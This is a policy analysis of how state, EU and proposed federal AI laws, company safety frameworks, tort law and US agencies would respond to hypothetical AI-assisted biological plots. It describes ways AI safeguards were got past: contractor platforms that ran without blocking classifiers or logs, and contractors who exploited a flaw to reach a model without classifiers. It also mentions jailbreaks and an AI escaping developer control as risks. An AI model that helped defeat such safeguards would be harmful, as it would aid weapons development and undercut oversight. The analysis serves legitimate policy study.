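In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict frontier AI bill, SB 1047. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, days after President Trump had signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, as National Law Review noted. In March 2026 she signed the final version, which is closer to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

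Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The bill had been idle for more than a year when senators began amending it on 11 May 2026, and it had passed both chambers by 29 May. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the Republican leaders of both chambers cosponsored the bill. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had "so far been unwilling", Springfield Business Journal reported. None of the three laws followed a biological attack. Illinois moved this quickly because it could copy other states' laws, so a legislature with a model law to follow may not need a crisis to pass one.

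The laws apply to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical".

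The companies must also report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds, and the one that best fits a biological attack is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An attack qualifies only if all of these are true.

1. A frontier model gave "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
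2. The model contributed materially to the harm.
3. The information it gave was not already public, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model).
4. Harm has resulted from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.

The third condition makes the "already online" defence part of the law, but a company cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. Lawyers could still argue about what counts as "substantially similar". For example, a chatbot might use only facts from published papers to work out why someone's experiment failed, even though no paper contains that diagnosis.

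A foiled plot fails the fourth condition because it harms nobody. A small attack is harder to classify. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously hurt. On a broader reading, it has also materialised if the attack hurt someone and could have killed or seriously hurt more than 50. Applying the strict reading to earlier attacks, as if an AI model had helped with each, shows how high its threshold is.

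| Attack | Killed or hurt | More than 50 killed or seriously injured? |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in Oregon salad bars, 1984 | More than 700 ill, 45 of them in hospital | No, if serious injury means a hospital stay |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 22 ill, of whom 5 died | No |
| Christchurch mosques, 2019 | 51 killed | Yes |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | 8 killed, 2 hurt | No |

Both biological attacks in the table would fall short. Prosecutors could have tried to apply the $1 billion property test to the anthrax letters, since the clean-up closed postal centres for years, but they would have had to count the closures as property damage.

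All three laws also require companies to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that notices a user planning to release a toxin next week has nothing to report under these laws, because the plan has not yet hurt anyone and so does not count as a critical safety incident.

California gives employees a better route by protecting staff who assess these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Current and former employees of AI companies were among the Wall Street Journal's sources on ChatGPT users who asked about biological weapons, so a similar disclosure to officials is plausible. The public might not learn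 what officials did with it, because California exempts both incident reports and employee reports from its public records law. A leak to a newspaper would put more pressure on legislators than a confidential report.

### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, to train it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including the ways a model could lower the barriers to making a weapon. Companies that sign a code of practice from July 2025 must always assess four risks, one of which is CBRN. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign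 must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A serious incident under the European Act can be one death, or serious harm to one person's health, if AI led to it directly or indirectly. The American laws set a higher threshold, at a catastrophe.

| Law | In force | Harm that requires a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Harm from a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
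| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | One death or serious harm to one person's health | "Without undue delay", and within 10 days of learning of a death under the code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

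The New York terms come from IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, and the Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft, a technology supplier. Under all three state laws, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million in Europe for breaking its duties, but no more than $1 million per violation in California. The American penalties can embarrass a large company but are too small to be likely to change its plans.

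In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period begins when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In Scenario C, the small attack in which the model's role is disputed, the developer would deny that its model had contributed materially, so it could also deny that the period had begun.

The laws also differ in whether officials can force a developer to withdraw a model. None of the three states can do this. The European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, even before an attack if its own evaluation raises serious concerns. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers only in August 2026, so nobody knows how willing it is to use them against a large American company.

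### The voluntary federal arrangements

The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk.

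On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It allows for later regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and outside safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to regulate itself.

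After a foiled plot, the White House could use these arrangements to ask the company for early access to its next model, or to ask its auditors to look at biological safeguards. A company facing a scandal would probably agree, but officials could not compel it to. The accord could also make developer rules less likely, because the president could point to it as the response, as a Canadian minister pointed to OpenAI's voluntary protocol after Tumbler Ridge.

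### What members of Congress have proposed

The five main federal proposals disagree about who should judge a model and when.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Introduced in June, now under revision by Trahan | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
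| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Before two House committees since November | National Security Agency (NSA), through review before release | None reported |
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in 2025, no vote | Energy Department, through compulsory testing | None reported |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | No published text | The government, subject to a court challenge | Overrides them |
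| Anthropic's draft | None | Private draft for members of Congress | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the most comprehensive of the introduced bills. It began as part of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the draft defined "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", terms that the state laws also use. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill has 11 cosponsors from both parties and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict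 a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

**The American AI Security Act** would require developers to give the NSA, the federal agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, access to each covered model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons or serious cyberattacks. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline.

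The main advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on anyone discovering a plot. It would also cover open models, which a developer cannot take back once people have downloaded them. But 60 days is a short time to measure uplift, since the 2025 trial with beginners spent almost that long on laboratory sessions alone. The NSA would have to rely mostly on expert testers and written questions, which are better for measuring a model's knowledge than for measuring what a person can do with its help.

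Trahan's bill gives the job to the Commerce Department. She told an audience in September that this would keep AI safety "out in the open" rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Gottheimer argues that outside testers have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace government reviewers. Biological weapons strongly support his argument, since some of the information needed to judge a model's answer is secret. But if the NSA missed a danger, the public might never find out why.

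**The Hawley–Blumenthal bill** would give the testing to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories. As introduced, S. 2938 would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing swarms of AI agents that had been hacking into public systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). As Kingdon's theory predicts, the sponsors wrote the bill before a crisis and then offered it as the answer. They could offer it again after a biological plot.

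**The Senate draft** would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Officials could block the release of models they judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat in the talks, also sponsors S. 3741, the leading bill on screening synthetic DNA, and could propose combining the two bills after an attack.

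**Anthropic's draft** would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from the developer's control.

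There is a reasonable argument for requiring a judge. An official who can stop a company's main product overnight could use the power to punish a critic or help a competitor, whereas a court would demand evidence and hear the company's answer. But the company is proposing strict conditions for when the government could stop the company's own models. After a foiled plot, the department would have to show that the same model was likely to help someone else hurt more than 50 people soon. A judge would then have to consider the question of uplift, which the 2025 trial could not settle.

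These thresholds also specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That risk can be described as one expected death a year or as a small chance of a disaster. A judge or company cannot tell from words like "foreseeable", "material" and "near-term" whether such a risk exceeds the threshold.

### Preemption

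The main obstacle to agreement on a federal law is preemption, which means that the law would override state laws on the same matter. Companies want one set of rules, and many Republicans want to stop large Democratic states from setting the rules for the whole country. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. In a 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal those laws by order.

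Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

California can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a company that follows that rule then complies with the state law too. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. So a federal reporting duty passed after an attack need not conflict with the state laws. The main dispute is over stricter state requirements, such as Illinois's yearly audits.

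An attack could leave developers with fewer duties. If Congress rushed through a bill that required incident reports and overrode state laws for three years, the bill might block Illinois's audits just before they began in 2028. Its sponsors could still tell voters that they had regulated AI. A count of new developer rules after an attack would therefore need to subtract any existing rules that the response cancelled.

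### The scenarios and the thresholds

| | Report after a foiled plot (Scenarios A and B) | Report after a small attack (Scenario C) | Action against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No | Only on the broader reading | None |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, if AI led to a death or serious harm | The Commission could restrict or withdraw it |
| June order and September accord | No | No | None, unless the company agrees |
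| FRONTIER Act | Depends on its final definition of an incident | Same | Emergency order, if catastrophe is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | None reported | None reported | Review before the next release or major change |
| S. 2938 | None reported | None reported | Testing, and no deployment without it |
| Anthropic's draft | Only if an evaluator saw an imminent risk | More likely | Court order, if more than 50 people or $1 billion is at risk |

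In Scenario A, the foiled toxin plot, the existing laws would do almost nothing. Nobody was hurt, and no recorded ricin plot has caused mass casualties, so a company could reasonably argue that its model never put 50 people at risk. It could make the same argument against the FRONTIER Act's emergency order and Anthropic's court order. If the American AI Security Act were law, the NSA could look more closely at the developer's next model, which would be the most useful federal response.

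Scenario B, in which a DNA supplier stops an order for part of a dangerous pathogen, fits the thresholds better because a pathogen that spreads could plausibly harm thousands. A commerce secretary or judge could take seriously the claim that other users might get the same help from the model. But the state laws still would not require the developer to file a report. The supplier would call the police, and the developer might first learn of the plot from the news.

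In Scenario C, several people have died, so the EU's reporting duty would apply if the AI had led to the deaths, even indirectly. The Commission would have to decide whether a developer must report an attack outside Europe. In the United States, the company could avoid reporting by denying that it gave expert-level help or by arguing that too few people died, so the US rule might go unused even though it seems written for this kind of case.

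These laws and bills focus mainly on what a model can do or what damage it has done, rather than on its users. They let the company decide whether to tell the police about someone who seems dangerous. After a foiled plot, the simplest amendment would be to add one clause to the definition of an incident so that it covers attempted attacks. If legislators passed such a clause within months of a plot, that would be good evidence that the plot had triggered it.

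### A new Congress and an unwilling president

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, won a House seat. He wants federal safety standards with independent checks and fines, and he will be able to argue in Congress for SB 53 as a ready-made text for a federal law.

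The majorities are large, but most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Republicans Hawley, Cruz and John Thune have already put their names to proposals for developer rules. But Cruz and Thune are backing one that overrides state laws, and many Democrats object to overriding them.

Trump could veto any bill Congress passed. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. With every member voting, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. That many Republicans have rarely defied him, but the deaths of constituents would make defying him easier.

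Trump may also have less reason to veto a law on biological weapons than one on AI in general. His administration has tightened rules on risky research and on DNA orders, and the accord he signed left room for future regulation. Cruz has described his interest in AI risk in terms of biological and nuclear threats. Republicans might accept a narrow duty to test for biological dangers and report them, while opposing a wider law on AI safety.

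Democratic leaders also have to decide which committees will handle AI. Ted Lieu of California has urged party leaders to create a select committee on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled it out. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he supports one. The work is already being divided, since Gottheimer's bill went to both the Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence committees, and Maggie Hassan has promised legislation from the Senate's Homeland Security committee.

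A biological plot would give each of these chairs grounds to hold hearings. The Homeland Security committees could treat it as terrorism, the Intelligence committees could ask what the agencies knew, and the Commerce committees could call the AI company to testify. Competing hearings would keep the story in the news but might delay legislation, as each committee tried to write its own bill. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to act as a rapid-response group, working out the causes of AI incidents for Congress. It could help members agree on what happened, but it has no power to advance a bill.

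### Before and after January

If the police uncovered a plot in the last weeks of December 2026, only California and the EU would have rules on AI developers in force, and neither would require a report of a foiled plot. Bills pending in Congress would lapse within weeks. Mike Johnson, the outgoing Republican speaker, said in September that AI companies "can self-police". A sponsor might try to add a clause to the annual defence bill, to which House leaders of both parties already want to add limits on chip exports. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the anthrax letters, but the president was pressing for it. This time the president would probably prefer to act on laboratories and DNA suppliers, which he can do partly without Congress.

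From January, the company whose chatbot the plotter used would face more laws and far more hostile questioning. New York and Illinois would have 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents in force, though a foiled plot would still not count as an incident. Within weeks, Democratic committee chairs could subpoena the company's records and call its chief executive to testify. Nearly every sponsor of a bill on AI developers would cite the case, but the bills would be newly introduced and have no committee votes behind them. Legislators in 2001 had a single existing list of offences to draw on, whereas in 2027 they would have at least five drafts that differ on who tests the models and whether states may set stricter rules.

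Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. New York or Illinois could add attempted attacks to its law's definition of an incident, unless Congress had already overridden that law.

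## When a developer had promised safeguards

The largest developers had made promises about biological weapons before any state required a plan from them. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people argued about where OpenAI had set its threshold for calling the police. If a model were used in a biological attack after its developer had publicly rated it as useful to bioterrorists and described the safeguards that made it fit to sell, the developer would also have to explain why those safeguards failed.

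### What the companies have declared

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this level, but later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop biological weapons.

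Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes two sets of measures. The first consists mainly of classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and retrains the classifiers to resist similar tricks. The second consists of more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

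Anthropic's safeguards aim to stop the model from helping with a long weapons project from start to finish, and to stop "universal jailbreaks", which reliably defeat the safeguards on many questions. They do not aim to stop tricks that work only now and then, or to withhold single facts that are commonly available. A plotter could therefore get a few useful answers without Anthropic having broken its promise.

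| Threshold | What the model could do | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons, and use them | Treats several Claude models as having this ability |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce expertise in creating novel weapons | Not crossed |
| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningfully help novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Treated as reached since July 2025 |

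By August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its CB-2 threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help threat actors but says they do not meet the new threshold. The change may be sensible, since a good textbook can also help significantly. After an attack, though, critics would say that the company had raised the threshold as its models approached it.

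*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that OpenAI told the public in April 2025 that its models were approaching "high risk" in biology. That July, it applied the High rating to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software for the user. OpenAI did this as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI had also said in June 2025 that it might notify the police in egregious cases. It did not break that promise by staying silent about the users in the Wall Street Journal's report, because "might" committed it to very little.

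### Who checks

Companies mostly check their own safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and senior managers decide. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the company's own report arguing that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy provides for a Risk Report every three to six months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's commentary, the company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review.

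One outside review did cover biological weapons. SecureBio, which had helped run the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, examined the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Andrew Liu of SecureBio called it the first review of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of a later Anthropic model, cites SecureBio's review as an example of how an outside assessor could see all the private evidence behind a rating, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

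SecureBio is expert but not fully independent. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that SecureBio licensed tests to several frontier labs in 2025, carried out evaluation projects for them and supplied data to help them filter dangerous biology out of training. It also has government contracts. Its virology test is one of the three public benchmarks that labs use most for biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio therefore helps both to design the tests and to judge the results. This is common in a young field where few people have the skills, but a lawyer would bring it up.

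The February report also left out the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers, an omission that reviewers of its text would have struggled to notice. Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts with one of its models, and staff read the 62 high-risk exchanges that did not come from its own teams or deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company had rated the risk in February as "very low" and now says it was "low". The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

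Outside review of biological risk has not become routine. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave outsiders a version to test for other risks but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risks. The critique agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the rating may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged chemical weapons. In one automated test, human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may understate what the model can do. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that autumn, but those sections covered misalignment and automated research.

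### An inquiry into Scenario C

Suppose that the developer in Scenario C, the small attack in which the model's role is disputed, had made a declaration like Anthropic's. Investigators would need to establish which model the suspect used and through which account. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports the company's statement that the older models it tested in 2025 could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research. Its current models can do more, so a difference of a few months in when a conversation took place could affect how much the company had to answer for. The suspect may also not have been an ordinary customer. In 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and for about two weeks they had access to one of its most capable models without the blocking classifiers.

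Investigators would next need to establish whether the safeguard worked. The classifier may have been off, it may have missed the danger, or the suspect may have found a way past it. It may also have let through information that the company never promised to block. The company could then truthfully say that no safeguard had failed, but that would sound bad to the public. Investigators could normally tell from the logs what had happened, but Anthropic's contractor platforms show that one fault can disable both a safeguard and its logs.

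Investigators would also ask what staff had known, and would want reports from people paid to find weaknesses, earlier flags on the suspect's account, and the unredacted safeguards report. When Anthropic disclosed the scientists' risky use of Claude in September 2026, it said that it had banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If an attacker later used similar methods, this disclosure would show both that the company knew of the danger and that it had acted. Investigators would look most closely at decisions to relax a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a classifier to block fewer harmless questions. Researchers had good reason to want this, but a victim's lawyer would ask whether the old version would have stopped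 the suspect.

Finally, investigators could compare the company's public statements with its records. If someone had carried out an attack through one of the unprotected platforms in March 2026, Anthropic would have had to correct its published rating of "very low" under subpoena instead of in its own report.

### Suing the developer

Victims could sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. They could also use product liability law, which can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful.

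Most of the chatbot suits so far concern suicide. In May 2025 the judge in a Florida case over a teenager's death declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and let negligence and product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, the chatbot's maker, and Google. She accepted that the app was a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company replied that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. That December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions.

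The Adams case is closer to a biological attack than the others because Adams had not used the chatbot or agreed to its terms. The Tumbler Ridge families are in a similar position. A biological case would also fit the Florida judge's distinction fairly well. Lawyers could argue that a classifier the company had left switched off was a fault in the product, and that the company plainly had a safer design available because it had advertised one.

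Causation would be harder. The 2025 trial's estimate of uplift falls well short of what a civil jury would need, and a declared safeguard adds a further step. Victims would have to show that the attack would probably have failed if the safeguard had worked as promised. As a made-up example, suppose that a working classifier would have blocked this suspect nine times in ten, and that he would have given up or failed four times in ten after being blocked, because other chatbots and books were available. The chance that a working safeguard would have prevented the attack is

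0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

which is below the half that a civil court requires, so the company could win even though its safeguard had failed.

The company would also blame the attacker. Courts often excuse a supplier when a criminal deliberately misuses its product. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued makers of ammonium nitrate, and in 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that the companies could not have foreseen the attack. But in 2005 a jury found the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, 68 per cent at fault for the 1993 bombing of its underground garage, and the bombers 32 per cent. An internal report had recommended in 1985 that the authority close the garage to the public. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011, ruling that the authority had been acting as a government body. An AI company could not use that defence.

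A developer that has declared its model past the threshold of significantly helping would-be poisoners is in a legal position closer to the Port Authority's than to the fertiliser makers', because it could hardly argue that a poisoning was unforeseeable. But the declaration is also its best evidence of reasonable care, especially if its safeguards were running and competitors had weaker ones. The developer would probably also argue that the suspect had broken its terms of use, and it might still raise a free speech defence.

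### Misleading claims about safety

Officials can act on a misleading claim without proving that it caused an attack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. In November 2024 it accused Evolv of overstating how well its AI-based security scanners detect weapons. A student in New York State had carried a knife past one of the scanners and stabbed another student. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

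Schools bought Evolv's scanners to find weapons, but few people choose a chatbot for its safeguards against terrorists. A developer could therefore argue that its claims about biological safeguards did not affect consumers' choices. State attorneys general, some of whom are investigating OpenAI, could sue under their states' consumer protection laws but would face the same argument.

California's SB 53 fits better. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies even if nobody is hurt, so it is one of the few existing rules that a foiled plot could trigger. The law also requires companies to follow their published plans, so some promises that used to be voluntary are already binding on developers in California. But each company writes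 its own plan and can rewrite it. If officials punished only broken promises, companies would also have a reason to promise less or to hedge their promises.

### Would a failed safeguard bring rules or prevent them?

The failure of a promised safeguard could persuade legislators that promises are not enough. It could also leave the developer with a defense, since the developer would say that it had done more than the law required and that a determined attacker had got past the safeguard anyway.

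The best evidence that failed promises lead to rules comes from accounting. American auditors still largely policed themselves when the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Firms reviewed one another's work, and weeks later Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean report. A Senate bill to create an audit regulator was struggling until June 2002, when WorldCom, another of Andersen's clients, disclosed a fraud of nearly $4 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 three weeks later, and it became part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July.

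Binding rules came even faster after criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, to shut down in May 2021. The Transportation Security Administration had relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines, but it issued its first binding directive within three weeks, although nobody had died. It already had the legal power to do so, whereas no federal agency has similar power over AI models.

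The chemical industry's experience shows that a promise of safeguards can instead delay rules while it seems to hold. After 11 September 2001, the industry's main trade association wrote a security code for members' plants while the industry fought a Senate bill to make such measures compulsory. Congress did not give the Department of Homeland Security power to set standards until 2006. No attack on a plant had tested the code, so this case does not show that a promise protects companies once it has failed. Facebook's promises did fail, but Congress still passed no general privacy law. The company had settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises in 2011, and in 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Canada's response to Tumbler Ridge is also evidence that promises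 can protect companies from rules, because the minister cited OpenAI's protocol as a reason to leave a reporting duty out of his bill.

In Scenario C, the developer would probably keep its shield for a while if the classifier had been running and the suspect had found a new way past it. It would lose the shield quickly if the classifier had been off or staff had ignored a warning, since legislators can understand these failures without settling the question of uplift. Even then, the Facebook case suggests that officials might punish the company and leave its competitors alone. A federal law on AI developers might require a second scandal, as accounting reform did.

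The company whose safeguard failed might also want the law. If it had spent heavily on safeguards, it would have a commercial reason to ask Congress to make its competitors pay for them too. Harvard's Belfer Center describes corporate safety frameworks as useful but unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure, and Anthropic has already proposed binding duties for large developers.

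## US agencies and tabletop exercises

Suppose Scenario A, the foiled toxin plot, begins when a landlord finds jars and a respirator in a rented garage and calls the local police. Officers arrest the tenant before he hurts anyone and find months of chatbot conversations on his laptop. The federal agencies that took up the case would have strong powers over the suspect and laboratories, but very few over the company that built the chatbot.

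### The FBI's case

The police would call the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each of its field offices. Federal law gives the attorney general the main responsibility for investigating terrorist crimes, and the FBI carries out the investigations. A public health laboratory would test the contents of the jars. In 1999, the CDC and the FBI helped set up a national network of laboratories for such cases.

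Prosecutors could charge the tenant with developing a toxin as a weapon, which carries up to life in prison, or with possessing one without a peaceful purpose. These laws have occasionally had gaps. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against a man accused of having ricin, because a reorganization of the regulations had accidentally excluded ricin from the offence. Congress corrected the wording within a year. Prosecutors could identify the exact line at fault, and hardly anyone had a reason to object to the change.

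The FBI's power over the AI company is limited to getting evidence. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators can make a provider preserve a customer's records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant to read them. The Act also lets a provider volunteer messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Courts have said little about how the Act applies to chatbots. If it does apply, a company that had noticed the tenant could lawfully have either called the FBI or kept quiet.

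Prosecutors would largely decide how much the public learned about the chatbot in the first weeks. If they quoted its answers in the criminal complaint, congressional staff would read them that evening. If they described only the jars and the tenant's intentions, the chatbot might remain a minor detail until the trial.

The bureau may also have less time for such cases than it used to. Nearly a quarter of its agents were working on immigration enforcement, according to figures Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025.

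### The agencies that license, inspect and warn

The Department of Health and Human Services, acting through the CDC, decides who may hold the select agents that threaten people. It can fine individuals up to $250,000 and organisations up to $500,000, before adjustment for inflation. But the tenant never registered, so the CDC would have no registration to revoke and no laboratory to inspect. The agency could still warn doctors and poison centres about the toxin. The health secretary can declare a public health emergency, which frees money and relaxes some rules, but would be very unlikely to do so when nobody was ill.

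The Department of Agriculture has matching powers over agents that threaten animals and plants, but it would have only a small role unless the tenant had been planning to attack farms.

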